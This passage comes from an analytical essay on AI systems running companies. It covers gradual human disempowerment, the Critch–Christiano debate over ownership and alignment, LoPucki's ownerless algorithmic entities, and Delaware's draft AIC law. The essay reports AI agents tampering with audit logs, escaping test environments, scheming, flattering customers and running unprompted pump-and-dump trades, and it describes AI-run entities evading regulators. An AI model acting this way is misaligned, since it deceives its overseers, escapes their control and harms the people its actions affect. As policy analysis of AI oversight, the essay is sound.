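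Developers adopted the tools at different times, so the researchers could compare each person's output before and after adoption, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a control group. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By the end of the study, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

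The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 percent to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 percent to about 84 percent. The share with a written human comment in the review fell from about 39 percent to about 21 percent, and many of the remaining human reviews were approvals with no comment. These are company-wide trends with no control group, so AI may not be the only cause.

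The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company's official target also did not capture the change in reviewing. An executive who looked only at merged pull requests would have seen output double without knowing that people were reading less of the code.

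The company, which gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, delegated work in the way that Kulveit and colleagues predict. This is not evidence that its owners lost control, because shareholders didn't review the code before AI arrived either. The company moved code review to software, and nothing in the study suggests that it couldn't move it back.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas that Anthropic measured. The company built the measure from internal records such as Slack messages, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, and outsiders have not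 yet checked it. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

The monitoring figures may be better evidence about control than the 26 percent figure. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. It blocked more than 20,000 decisions in August, or about one in 47,000. Raj adds that a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. The people who supervise the tasks presumably see much more of the work. Software already does most of the checking, under rules that people set.

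People also still seem to choose the goals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. An owner can delegate many decisions about how to do the work and still be in charge. The figures would be much better evidence for Kulveit and colleagues if people began to hand over the choice of goals as well.

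Even then, the figures would show who does the work, but an owner loses control only when she wants to change what the company does and can't. To find out whether that has happened, researchers would have to watch an owner try. She might order an AI-run company to drop a profitable product, or to manage without its AI system for a month, and they could record whether the company obeyed and what it lost as a result. Neither He and colleagues nor Anthropic ran such a test, so their numbers don't show whether an owner who leaves the company alone could still intervene if she wanted to.

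## The view that human owners keep companies serving people

An owner who never intervenes hasn't necessarily lost anything. Ruth Brandt may leave her battery company alone because its AI manager runs it well and pays her the profits. If humans own the companies and the AI systems are aligned with those owners, the new wealth belongs to people, who can spend it on staying alive and anything else they like. It wouldn't matter much that the owners no longer understand the factories.

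Defenders of this view claim that human legal ownership of companies, combined with reasonably good AI alignment, would prevent the failures in multipolar stories. They don't claim that ownership is enough by itself, since legal title does little to help an owner whose manager is robbing her. If a story still ends badly, they suspect that at least one of its AI systems was misaligned all along.

### Where the profits stop

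Christiano made this objection in the comments under Critch's post. He wrote that a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would automate, trade and produce just as Critch's companies do, because that is how to make money. He accepted that competition forces companies to produce and reinvest heavily, but said we can't infer from this what happens to the eventual proceeds. He asked Critch to show where in the story the proceeds stop reaching shareholders.

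Two scenes bothered him in particular. In the first, Critch's board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity, but an aligned chief executive could explain it to them. In the second, the companies leave the planet short of food and oxygen while still finding the electricity and materials for new factories. Aligned systems would presumably work just as hard to secure oxygen.

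Critch answered by describing the automated chief executive in more detail. At first it meets the board regularly, and the directors' corrections keep it close to what they want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. It may warn the directors that its decisions will then suit them less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can safely stop alone, and they never agree to slow down together. Critch mentions antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, as one obstacle. The company drifts away from what its directors wanted even though the chief executive follows their instructions throughout.

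Christiano considered this a clear case of misalignment. An aligned chief executive would know without a board meeting that its directors don't want to suffocate. Alignment researchers are trying to prevent exactly this kind of system, which pleases the board with each decision while moving further and further from what the board wants.

Both men conceded some points. Critch was willing to call his companies misaligned, though he preferred "imperfectly aligned", because he sees alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it dangerous to treat nearly complete alignment as complete. He also agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees and that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. He also expected many customers to be fairly happy with misaligned systems like those Critch described, which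 would perform well in audits and keep boards content. This weakens the ownership view more than his other concessions do, because it means commercial pressure might not produce safe enough AI.

By the end, Christiano and Critch were closer than they had sounded at first. Both expect AI systems in these stories to fall short of what their owners want, and neither argument requires the systems to own anything. Christiano thinks the fix is mostly to build better-aligned systems, while Critch thinks competition will keep pushing owners to accept the shortfall unless they learn to bargain with one another. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on how hard the check-ins are. On this view, a system was only slightly misaligned to begin with if a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, but badly misaligned if a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into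 training it.

Christiano's premise that companies aim to benefit their shareholders drew a further comment, that companies actually aim for a high share price. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, by trapping her as a customer and overcharging her, or by destroying a rival whose shares she also owns. Ruth controls 60 percent of Brandt Cells, so she can tell the manager not to pollute the river. The scattered shareholders whom Berle and Means described have no such power, even if every company's AI system is perfectly obedient.

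### Stockholders of last resort

Alexander thinks humans will always be the final owners because people have to put up the money for the first company. If that company invests in a second, and the second in a third, anyone who follows the chain of ownership back will eventually reach people.

The argument is right that ownership traces back to humans, provided that every company has an owner and only humans and companies can be owners. This holds however many companies are in the chain, but it fails if one link is an ownerless body, such as a nonprofit, or if a legislature lets AI systems hold shares. Even when the chain does end with humans, they may receive no money from it, since every company along it could reinvest all its earnings.

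If the money does come back, there could be an enormous amount of it. *Ascended Economy?* describes an economy that has outgrown its few billion consumers so far that the rich order glacier water from Pluto. Alexander would be happy enough with that for a while. But he thinks that in the long run society would have swapped the political problem of regulating companies for the scientific problem of giving AI systems good goals, which he considers a very bad trade.

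### Would AI systems get rich by working?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to income. If human wages disappear, some people still own capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. If the AI systems earn no wages either, all income comes from capital, which humans own.

Paying the AI systems might not change much. Computing power is quick to build, so the supply of AI workers could grow until their wages barely covered the cost of running them, as happens to human wages in Malthus's theory of population. If their wages stayed higher, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. This assumes that governments would still work for people, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

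Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes owners to delegate to AI systems. It probably does, but it doesn't obviously push them to give away their capital. An owner can tell her AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and be as competitive as anyone while still owning everything. AI systems would need some other route to wealth. Lawmakers might grant them property rights, or the systems might stay in charge of human money while serving its owners badly.

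Critics of the paper don't all treat this as certain. A commenter on the forum LessWrong listed three conditions under which human capital owners would stay in charge:

- the makers of AI systems can prevent serious lying and tampering with measurements if they want to;
- no powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights before it is fairly confident that they are aligned;
- no great war breaks out that could destroy humanity or consume all its resources.

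The commenter guessed that there is perhaps a 20 percent chance that AI systems able to replace humans will secretly scheme against them, and perhaps another 10 percent chance of serious deception without scheming. These guesses leave a sizeable chance that the first condition fails. The commenter agreed that if any of the three conditions failed, it would be hard to restore.

One of the paper's co-authors replied that formal rights may not be what counts, because competition will lead to AI systems making the decisions in practice. He added that he had very little sense of what his own stocks were doing. The commenter answered that people who don't understand their shares still profit from them, since modern companies return most of their surplus to investors who have never set foot in them. The commenter then asked what would make those investors lose their purchasing power. The co-author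 had mentioned bad outcomes that come from many companies competing at once, but he gave no worked example of shareholders going broke, so the commenter had the stronger argument on that narrow point.

The best answer comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself, which tries to build the strongest case for the other side and finds it more convincing than expected. It describes a scenario in which about twenty companies develop advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Slightly misaligned products sell well because they flatter people and give them an edge over their neighbors. Customers come to accept that AI systems spend some resources on their own projects, and they stop wanting to hear warnings. Cautious people buy shares and keep up for a time, but they start fewer AI companies and have to use the same misaligned systems to compete. The human share of the economy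 shrinks with owners' consent. Even so, the paper considers scenarios in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

### What oversight costs

Much of the dispute comes down to how much growth a company gives up by serving its owners. Suppose Brandt Cells and a rival start with equal assets and reinvest everything. The rival's AI manager consults nobody, and the firm grows by 12 percent a year. Ruth insists on reviewing the large decisions, which holds Brandt Cells to 8 percent. After *t* years, Brandt Cells' share of their joint assets is

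1.08^t / (1.08^t + 1.12^t)

After 20 years the share is 4.66 / (4.66 + 9.65), or about 33 percent, and after 60 years it is about 10 percent. The result is very different if serving Ruth lowers growth by only a tenth of a percentage point a year.

| Growth given up each year | Share after 20 years | Share after 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points (8% against 12%) | 33% | 10% |
| 1 point (11% against 12%) | 46% | 37% |
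| 0.1 points (11.9% against 12%) | just under 50% | 49% |

Ruth isn't poor even in the worst case. Her company is about a hundred times its original size after 60 years, but the rival is nearly nine times as large as hers and can outbid her for land and power. The length of the growth gap also matters. If Brandt Cells grows 4 points slower for ten years and then matches the rival's rate, its share stays at about 41 percent from then on. This is relevant to Critch, who agreed that the long-run cost is tiny but worried that ruthless companies would win quickly in the early years.

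The calculation ignores the rival's owners. If they are human and the rival's AI manager is aligned, wealth has moved from a cautious owner to reckless ones, but humans still own all of it. The 10 percent figure measures a loss to humanity only if the rival's manager has stopped serving its shareholders. If AI managers could be trusted to serve their shareholders, Ruth could also cancel her reviews and grow at 12 percent.

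Christiano estimated that if the average investor saves 99 percent of their income and you save only 95 percent, your share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. He added that taxes typically move far more than that from high savers to low savers. The loss is smaller under the simple assumption that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved. Your wealth then grows about 6,900-fold, or 10,000^(0.95/0.99), so you keep 69 percent of your original share.

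But people would have to save much more than they do now. Christiano put the global savings rate at about 25 percent, and by the same formula someone who kept saving 25 percent would end up with roughly a thousandth of her original share, although she would be ten times richer. She might save more than that, since it is hard to spend three quarters of an enormous income.

### Shulman's argument from space travel

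Christiano supported the claim that the disadvantage is tiny by citing an older argument by Carl Shulman about colonizing the universe. Shulman imagined two civilizations that start spreading at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would end up with almost as much territory as the Locusts, because they can also expand at close to top speed and start building happy lives once there is nowhere left to expand.

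Their probes would have to carry extra instructions to do this. A probe already needs a huge amount of data for navigation and manufacturing, so the instructions might add one part in a billion to the data and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind. That handicap would eventually be fatal in an endless universe, but it wouldn't have time to matter in ours, because the race ends as distant galaxies recede out of reach.

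Robin Hanson, whose work on such races Shulman was discussing, agreed that the strategy works but said it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

The argument applies only partly to companies. Shulman calculated the resources that software uses by having a goal, which are close to nothing, whereas Critch was worried about the time directors spend checking the goal while competitors press ahead. Shulman could also assume that error-correcting codes would preserve the probes' instructions almost perfectly, but nobody can yet give Ruth that assurance about a manager whose developers trained it to be productive.

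Both growth figures may be right, for different AI systems. If the AI manager is well aligned, paying dividends and keeping the water clean should cost a company very little, and the growth gap seems closer to 0.1 points. If the manager's alignment is doubtful, the owner has to keep checking, and a gap of several points is believable, though nobody has measured it. The software company that He and colleagues studied let its rate of human review fall as AI multiplied its output, so at least one firm already seems to find checking expensive. Human ownership therefore protects people best when the AI systems are already trustworthy.

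### Whether governments would step in

Shulman also argued in the comments on Critch's post that boards don't have to solve the bargaining problem alone, because governments can force companies to slow down. In 2021 the US economy was worth more than $20 trillion and China's more than $14 trillion, and both countries regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, the advisers would warn them that they and everyone else were about to die. Shulman thought the few powers involved would respond out of self-preservation, as they have to the threat of nuclear war, rather than as they have to climate change.

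He allowed one exception, in which AI lets small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers can stop them. He also conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought this unlikely. Critch was less confident, giving at least a 10 percent chance this century to a race in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out, and about 3 percent to a takeover by a single power.

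Shulman's case depends on AI advisers being honest, not on who owns the companies. A government can shut down a firm that nobody owns if it can find the firm's buildings and computers.

### Most people own very little

Even if all of this works, it protects only people who own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that only "a small fraction" of humans would live off capital and that economic power would likely become highly concentrated. Someone who lives on wages and owns no shares would lose her income even if humans still owned all of the world's wealth.

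Alexander hoped that governments and charities would give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy. This would make everyone an owner, and it would be cheap in an economy a hundred times larger than today's. But somebody has to decide to give out the shares, and workers whom Brandt Cells no longer needs could not strike to demand them. They would depend on Ruth's generosity, or on a government that still taxes her for their benefit.

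## The view that companies with no human behind them are a danger in themselves

LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that a company with no human behind it would be much more dangerous than one that uses AI on behalf of a human owner. A human owner like Ruth Brandt may not understand her battery company, and she may keep all its profits, but the police can arrest her, her neighbors can shame her, and she drinks the same water as everyone else.

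He defines an algorithmic entity as a legal entity controlled by an algorithm, with no human controller. A person may have written the algorithm and chosen its goals, but must no longer be able to change it. Brandt Cells under its AI manager doesn't qualify, because Ruth can still dismiss the manager. It would qualify if she arranged for software to direct the company permanently and then gave up her shares. American LLC law already allows something like this, as Bayern argues in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019).

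Strictly speaking, the AI system owns nothing, because such a company either has no owner or is owned by another company of the same kind. In practice this is close to AI ownership, because no human has the right to take the profits, sell the company or close it.

LoPucki gives several reasons why people might set up companies like this and give up control of them. Terrorists might want a company that keeps raising money after they die. A rich person might trust software to carry out his wishes after his death more faithfully than a charity would. Others might do it out of curiosity, as some people write computer viruses. A founder might also want to avoid blame. If he tells the system only to maximize returns and it later commits crimes, prosecutors may be unable to prove that he intended them, and could charge him only with launching the system recklessly.

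### What ownership adds to control

LoPucki points out that a program that encrypts people's files and demands bitcoin to unlock them may not need a company to commit the crime or receive the ransom. But without one, it can't lease a building, open a bank account or sue anyone. It could pretend to be a human, but that would be fraud from the start, and business partners would expect to meet the same person again. A company would give it a lawful identity and could send a different employee to the next meeting without surprising anyone.

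A company with no human owner gives an AI system several things that a manager's job does not:

- **Assets that survive the founder.** If Ruth dies, her heirs get her shares and can replace the AI manager. Nobody inherits a company that has no owner.
- **Standing in court.** The company can sue a supplier who takes its money and delivers nothing, and no owner can order it to drop the case.
- **The ability to hire people and buy computing power.** An AI manager can do this too, but only until its owner cancels the budget.
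- **Power over its human helpers.** Colin Marsh, the nominee who held Brandt Cells for an AI system, could have dismissed the system and kept the company. If a second company under the system's direction held the shares, Marsh would be only a director, and that company could remove him at any time.
- **No person with a motive to stop.** Nobody inside the company fears prison, feels guilty or has to live near the factory.

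Helpers might not be hard to find. LoPucki describes an established trade in nominee directors who do as they are told. Two of them had each held more than 4,000 directorships.

An owner can already let an AI system use her company's property, lawyers and staff, but she can later change her mind, or someone can make her change it. This is the main difference from a company with no human behind it, and most of LoPucki's argument depends on it.

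### Why crime would come first

LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime and terrorism, where their human competitors risk prison. In lawful business they would compete with human-owned companies that can buy the same software. He mentions one commentator's suggestion of an automated assassination broker, which could match killers with customers from behind an anonymous LLC and pass its fees through layers of other companies.

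A person who plans a bombing risks his life, whereas an algorithmic entity risks only the money it spends on the plan. It also has no friends or relatives to talk it out of the idea. It might try to preserve itself, but only if that helped it achieve its goal.

Courts can take such entities' money, so LoPucki goes too far when he also writes that they are impossible to punish. He concedes that a threat might deter an entity from using a particular method, though not from pursuing its goal. If the goal is profit, a large enough fine should deter the entity from a crime much as it would deter Ruth. Fines would not work on an entity whose goal is destruction, or on one that has nothing left to seize.

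The assassination broker would also need human killers, whom the police can arrest. LoPucki cites research finding that front men usually confess when investigators confront them. But they might know only the address their instructions come from, and the entity could hire someone else.

### One willing accomplice

Before LoPucki's article, Bayern had argued that algorithmic entities would add little to what AI systems can already do with one willing human collaborator. Companies already own most AI systems, and their managers can give those systems as much control as they like. If the managers hand over all control, the company looks just like an algorithmic entity.

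LoPucki replied that an algorithmic entity with no human collaborator could be more ruthless, since there are things almost any human would refuse to do, and would be harder to deter. It would also be easier to copy, because a program can be running under a new company within hours, while a gang that wants to expand has to find, motivate and trust new people.

The point about ruthlessness is the weakest. A criminal can tell his AI system to do whatever it takes and then not check what it does. And a system trained to refuse to help with crimes may be less ruthless than he is.

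Copying is a better argument, although LoPucki's example makes it sound safer for the entity than it is. He imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 percent chance of banning algorithmic entities, and says that an entity with a copy in each would expect to survive in one. One is the average number of survivors. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that every copy is banned is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

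So the entity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving somewhere. With copies in thirty such jurisdictions, the chance rises to about 96 percent. But governments often adopt one another's laws or agree on common ones, and if they all made the same decision, extra copies would not help.

For most of the crimes in question, a human with an AI system as a tool could do the same harm:

| Harm | Criminal using an AI system | Company with no human controller |
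|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Possible already | Much the same |
| Laundering money through shell companies | Possible already | Much the same |
| Brokering assassinations | Possible, but the broker risks prison | Only the killers and customers risk prison |
| Running many linked companies | Possible, but his arrest may expose or stop them all | No single arrest stops them |
| Continuing after the founder's death or arrest | Needs a successor, or software he has already left in charge | Continues while it can pay its bills |

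The criminal could therefore start nearly everything on the list, but he would have more trouble keeping it going. This difference is one of degree, since human gangs often survive the arrest of their leaders. If the criminal starts his software and then can't stop it, he has come close to creating an algorithmic entity without registering a company.

LoPucki thinks such entities are inevitable because they react faster than human-controlled businesses, don't lose knowledge when staff leave, and can't be held responsible in any meaningful way. But Brandt Cells gets the first two advantages from its AI manager while Ruth still owns it. Only the third would require her to give up the company, and honest owners have little reason to do that when the company is profitable. His argument therefore better supports the prospect of a dangerous minority of companies than Critch's Production Web, where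 automated companies take over almost every industry. That minority could still grow large if it paid no dividends and reinvested all its profits.

### Hiding among ordinary companies

An algorithmic entity would be hard to pick out because many ordinary companies also conceal who is behind them. An investigator tracing layers of ownership can end up in countries that don't record who owns a company. When LoPucki wrote, probably no American state required companies to disclose their beneficial owners.

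He cites an experiment in which J. C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 businesses that set up companies for clients, in 181 countries. Almost half did not ask for government-issued photo identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. An AI system could have written the same requests.

An algorithmic entity would find it harder to hide its nature at the top of the economy, because anyone who controls more than 5 percent of a public company's shares in the United States has to disclose it. LoPucki accepts that such an entity would have to commit securities fraud to control a public company without revealing what it is. In Critch's story about DAOs, the DAO that buys controlling shares in major real estate companies would have this problem if those companies were listed.

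### Governments that sell registrations

Even if a government found these companies, it might struggle to get rid of them. LoPucki explains that a company can register almost anywhere and do business almost anywhere else, and that the law of the place where it registered mostly decides who may control it and what it must disclose. Governments compete for the fees from registrations and renewals, which made up more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. If Delaware banned algorithmic entities, founders could register them elsewhere and Delaware would lose the fees.

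Existing companies could leave too. LoPucki examined eight jurisdictions outside the United States, including Germany, the Cayman Islands and India, and found that six offered at least one way for a company to move its registration both in and out. China and Japan offered none. Such a move changes the law that governs the company without moving any of its offices or equipment.

But a company can't easily move a factory, and LoPucki grants that a government can seize whatever a company keeps on its territory. He also grants that governments might succeed in regulating the algorithms directly, but he treats that as a question of technology and assumes they will fail. This is a very large assumption, because where a company is registered matters much less if officials can switch off its computers. His argument is strongest for businesses made up mostly of software and money, and weaker for ones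 that own mines and factories.

Bayern had earlier said that legislatures could easily change the law if they disliked algorithmic entities, and LoPucki answered that competition for registrations makes such changes impossible. In his 2019 essay, Bayern called LoPucki's reaction one of "honest horror" and put off discussing the entities' overall benefits and dangers. He still thought legislatures could repeal the statutes, and noted that these companies would remain subject to regulation and to lawsuits seeking their dissolution. A company whose software failed to hire a lawyer would lose by default any case brought against it. But he expected that if one state allowed such companies, the others would recognize them, which supports LoPucki's point that a single state's ban would achieve little.

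### A taxi service with no company to shut down

The self-funding ride-hailing app in *Ascended Economy?* avoids the registration problem by having no company. Alexander imagines a programmer writing it after a government has banned Uber. He notes that Uber's core app is already automated, and that the offices and executives are for things like marketing and public relations.

The authorities probably wouldn't need to arrest every driver and passenger, as Alexander suggests they would. Drivers work on public streets in cars with license plates, so heavy fines for a few might scare off many others. The police could shrink the service a good deal this way, even if they never destroyed it.

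The lack of a controller would matter even if the government only wanted to make the service safer. If it ordered ride-hailing companies to check drivers' criminal records, Uber could comply, but a service with no controller might have nobody who could add the check to its app. If a human gang ran an equally illegal service, at least one member could change the software.

The app is hard to shut down, but it can't sue a driver who cheats it, and it would struggle to insure its passengers or lease a fleet of cars. LoPucki's companies can do all of this because they are registered, though a government can revoke that registration. An AI system might try to get the benefits of both by running its lawful business through a company and its illegal business through an app.

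### What it would take to stop them

LoPucki thinks governments would need to make four changes:

1. Regulate artificial general intelligence directly, by requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers have installed them.
2. Prohibit algorithms from controlling legal entities.
3. Require every entity to reveal its beneficial owners.
4. Trace international payments automatically and in real time, which would mean changing treaties.

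A ban on AI-controlled companies is only one of the four changes. Without the third, officials would have trouble finding the companies they had banned. They would also need to check the names they received, since an AI system could have a nominee claim to be the owner.

The paperwork for disclosing owners would cost little, because the vast majority of companies have a single beneficial owner. Those who profit from the present system would lose more. Governments would have to stop competing in a market worth billions of dollars a year, and some small states and countries depend heavily on that income. Disclosure would also expose bribery, tax evasion and money laundering, so the people involved would fight it. Limits on programming could slow innovation and weaken automated weapons. LoPucki gives no total for these losses, but he says ending the competition would be so disruptive that it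 is "almost impossible".

He was too pessimistic about one step, requiring American companies to report their beneficial owners. A bill to do this had been before Congress for nearly a decade, and he cited a forecast that gave an earlier version a 1 percent chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it in 2025.

LoPucki also warns that governments may have limited time to pass reforms. If algorithmic entities become rich first, they could pay for campaigns against the reforms. The US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision lets corporations spend money to influence elections, and they can often hide where the money came from. Human-owned companies can already fund such campaigns, and he suspects that buyers of anonymous companies were behind much of the opposition to the American bill.

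## The view that legal status for AI-run companies makes them safer

LoPucki wanted governments to prohibit algorithms from controlling legal entities. Other lawyers have the same worry but think AI systems will run businesses even if the law forbids it, so it would be safer to register those businesses, record what they do and make sure they have money to compensate anyone they harm.

People often confuse two versions of this idea. In one, AI systems run companies that humans own, so Ruth Brandt would keep her shares in the battery company Brandt Cells. In the other, AI systems own property themselves and could buy her shares.

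### Telling one AI system from another

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined case in which a man in 2030 lets an AI assistant fix his slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, and the copies consult models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his house has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

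Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identification to deal with cases like this. Thin identity ties each act of an AI system to a human, as a bank's identity checks tie a payment to a customer. Thick identity separates one AI agent from another, so that each has stable, coherent goals and a court can penalize the right one.

Punishing the humans doesn't always work, so thin identity may not be enough. Suppose a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company may have had no way of knowing what he planned, but he could have chosen not to do it. An AI system's owner may also have no way of knowing what the system will do. Arbel and colleagues cite research in which AI agents trained to trade stocks began running pump-and-dump schemes, in which a trader pushes up a stock's price before selling it, without being asked to. They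 argue that a penalty could deter such an agent directly, even if the agent isn't conscious, as long as the penalty sets back the agent's goals.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Every official act would need a secure digital certificate unique to the company. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other AI systems. For example, Ruth's AI manager might give one system permission only to buy cathode powder.

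This supplies thin identity because the law would require identifiable human owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop without anyone imposing it. An AI system needs money, energy and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold all three. A manager that shared its certificate with a system that had different goals might lose those resources, so it would choose its subordinates carefully. Careless companies would go broke. The survivors would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and the threat of damages would keep them fairly law-abiding even if no AI system inside them cared about the law.

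The certificate seems useful for businesses that want honest customers. Criminals would have little reason to use one, and Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough. They favor laws that require a certificate for access to things that are hard to do without, such as American markets and computing power. This is also part of their reply to LoPucki's warning that AI-run companies would register wherever the rules were weakest. A manager could still use an uncertified system for wrongdoing, and courts would need a way to link that system to the manager.

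The argument for thick identity has a more serious problem. If Ruth withdraws all the spare cash every month, a fine costs her money and barely affects her AI manager. To deter the manager, the company has to keep resources that the manager expects to use for its own goals. So the better the deterrent works, the less Ruth benefits from owning the company. Competition would also favor companies that keep their resources, which is roughly how the companies in Critch's Production Web grow. Arbel and colleagues include gradual disempowerment among the objections they address.

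### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware has drafted a law for a similar kind of company, while some other states have barred AI systems from legal personhood. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) announced the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, in July. They argue that a ban would probably fail, and that without a legal form AI-run commerce would move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Both have an interest in the plan going ahead, because Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee that admits companies, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the partnership that is developing the rules for industry.

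The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would put an AI agent in charge of each company's business. It would also make the AI the company's agent in the legal sense, which DeMott said a program could not be. Each AIC would have a single member, roughly an owner, who must keep enough capital in it. The bill's company law would allow that member to be a human or another company, but only Delaware entities could apply to the trial. The AI manager would have to record everything it does.

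The trial, or "regulatory sandbox", would last 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test. Applicants would have to swear that they could shut the agent down. AICs could not go into banking. They could deal only with businesses and other organizations, and would have to warn them in advance. Officials could suspend a test immediately.

The company would own the assets, so news reports that the AI agent could own them are misleading. The member could take out profits, read every record, retrain the agent, sell its whole interest or dissolve the company at any time. Under the draft, only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction.

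The draft also makes it hard to create an ownerless company of the kind LoPucki feared. An AIC dissolves if it has no member, and one AIC can't be the member of another. However, the draft doesn't expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that is the member of a second AIC. The committee could reject that arrangement during the trial, but a permanent law would have to address it.

The best argument for the AIC is that it improves on what Ruth could do anyway, which is to set up an ordinary LLC with an almost empty bank account and let an AI system make all its decisions. If she used an AIC, its victims would have a record of what happened and a defendant with some money. Fraud would also be easier to prove, because the draft presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can work out from its training and intends the foreseeable results of its acts.

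### Who pays for the warehouse

Suppose Brandt Cells forms an AIC to sell reconditioned battery packs and gives it $500,000. The AI manager ships faulty packs that burn down a customer's warehouse, causing $5 million of damage. The customer can recover the $500,000. The draft appears to protect Brandt Cells from paying the rest if the AIC had adequate capital when it shipped the packs. Brandt Cells would lose this protection if it had used the AIC to commit fraud or willfully break the law, or had let the AIC do business that Brandt Cells should have known was outside its stated purpose.

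But other clauses require the member to keep adding capital as necessary, and they let the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. The fire leaves the AIC at least $4.5 million short. Read literally, these clauses could make Brandt Cells pay the shortfall, although the draft also says that a member isn't liable "by way of contribution" just for being the member. A court would have to reconcile these provisions. The legal scholar Ann Lipton has also questioned whether the AIC would protect owners as intended, according to Jenkins (2026).

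If the protection holds, the customer bears most of the loss and Brandt Cells has less reason to be careful. Frank Burns, a Delaware legislator, fears that this would encourage companies to use riskier models (Delaware Public Media, *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). If the protection fails, few companies may want to join. The bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to take part. A high capital requirement would reduce the problem, but the draft leaves the amount to the Secretary of State.

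The records may also be of limited use. The AI manager would write them, and Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) points to recent reports of AI agents manipulating audit logs. Regulators could examine an AIC's records, but the draft exempts the material regulators collect from Delaware's public records law, so outsiders would have trouble checking whether the trial had made anything safer.

Even perfect records would not solve Critch's main problem, because in version 1c of the Production Web, competition between countries weakens the reporting rules. Delaware already faces a mild form of this pressure. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. It also reports that Patibanda-Sanchez described a new type of company as a huge benefit to that revenue. She hopes to make the AIC permanent if the trial goes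 well.

The proposal has moved slowly since July. In September, WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* covered law professors' doubts about who would be accountable and worries about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, answered that those environments were software containers, whereas Delaware's sandbox is a set of legal rules. His answer clears up the word "sandbox", but officials would still need software that stops an agent when they order it to.

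James Comer, who chairs the investigative committee of the US House of Representatives, demanded Delaware's documents in an October letter, concerned that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. Governor Matt Meyer noted that the letter had come just before an election and said he would wait a few days. Delaware Public Media also found that the state had paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September. The state's AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported in mid-November that nobody had introduced the bill. At the end of the month, Fasken described it as waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027.

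### Property for the AI systems themselves

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the inventors of the A-corp, went further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), where they proposed giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. Their aim is to protect humans, and the argument doesn't depend on AI systems having feelings or deserving anything.

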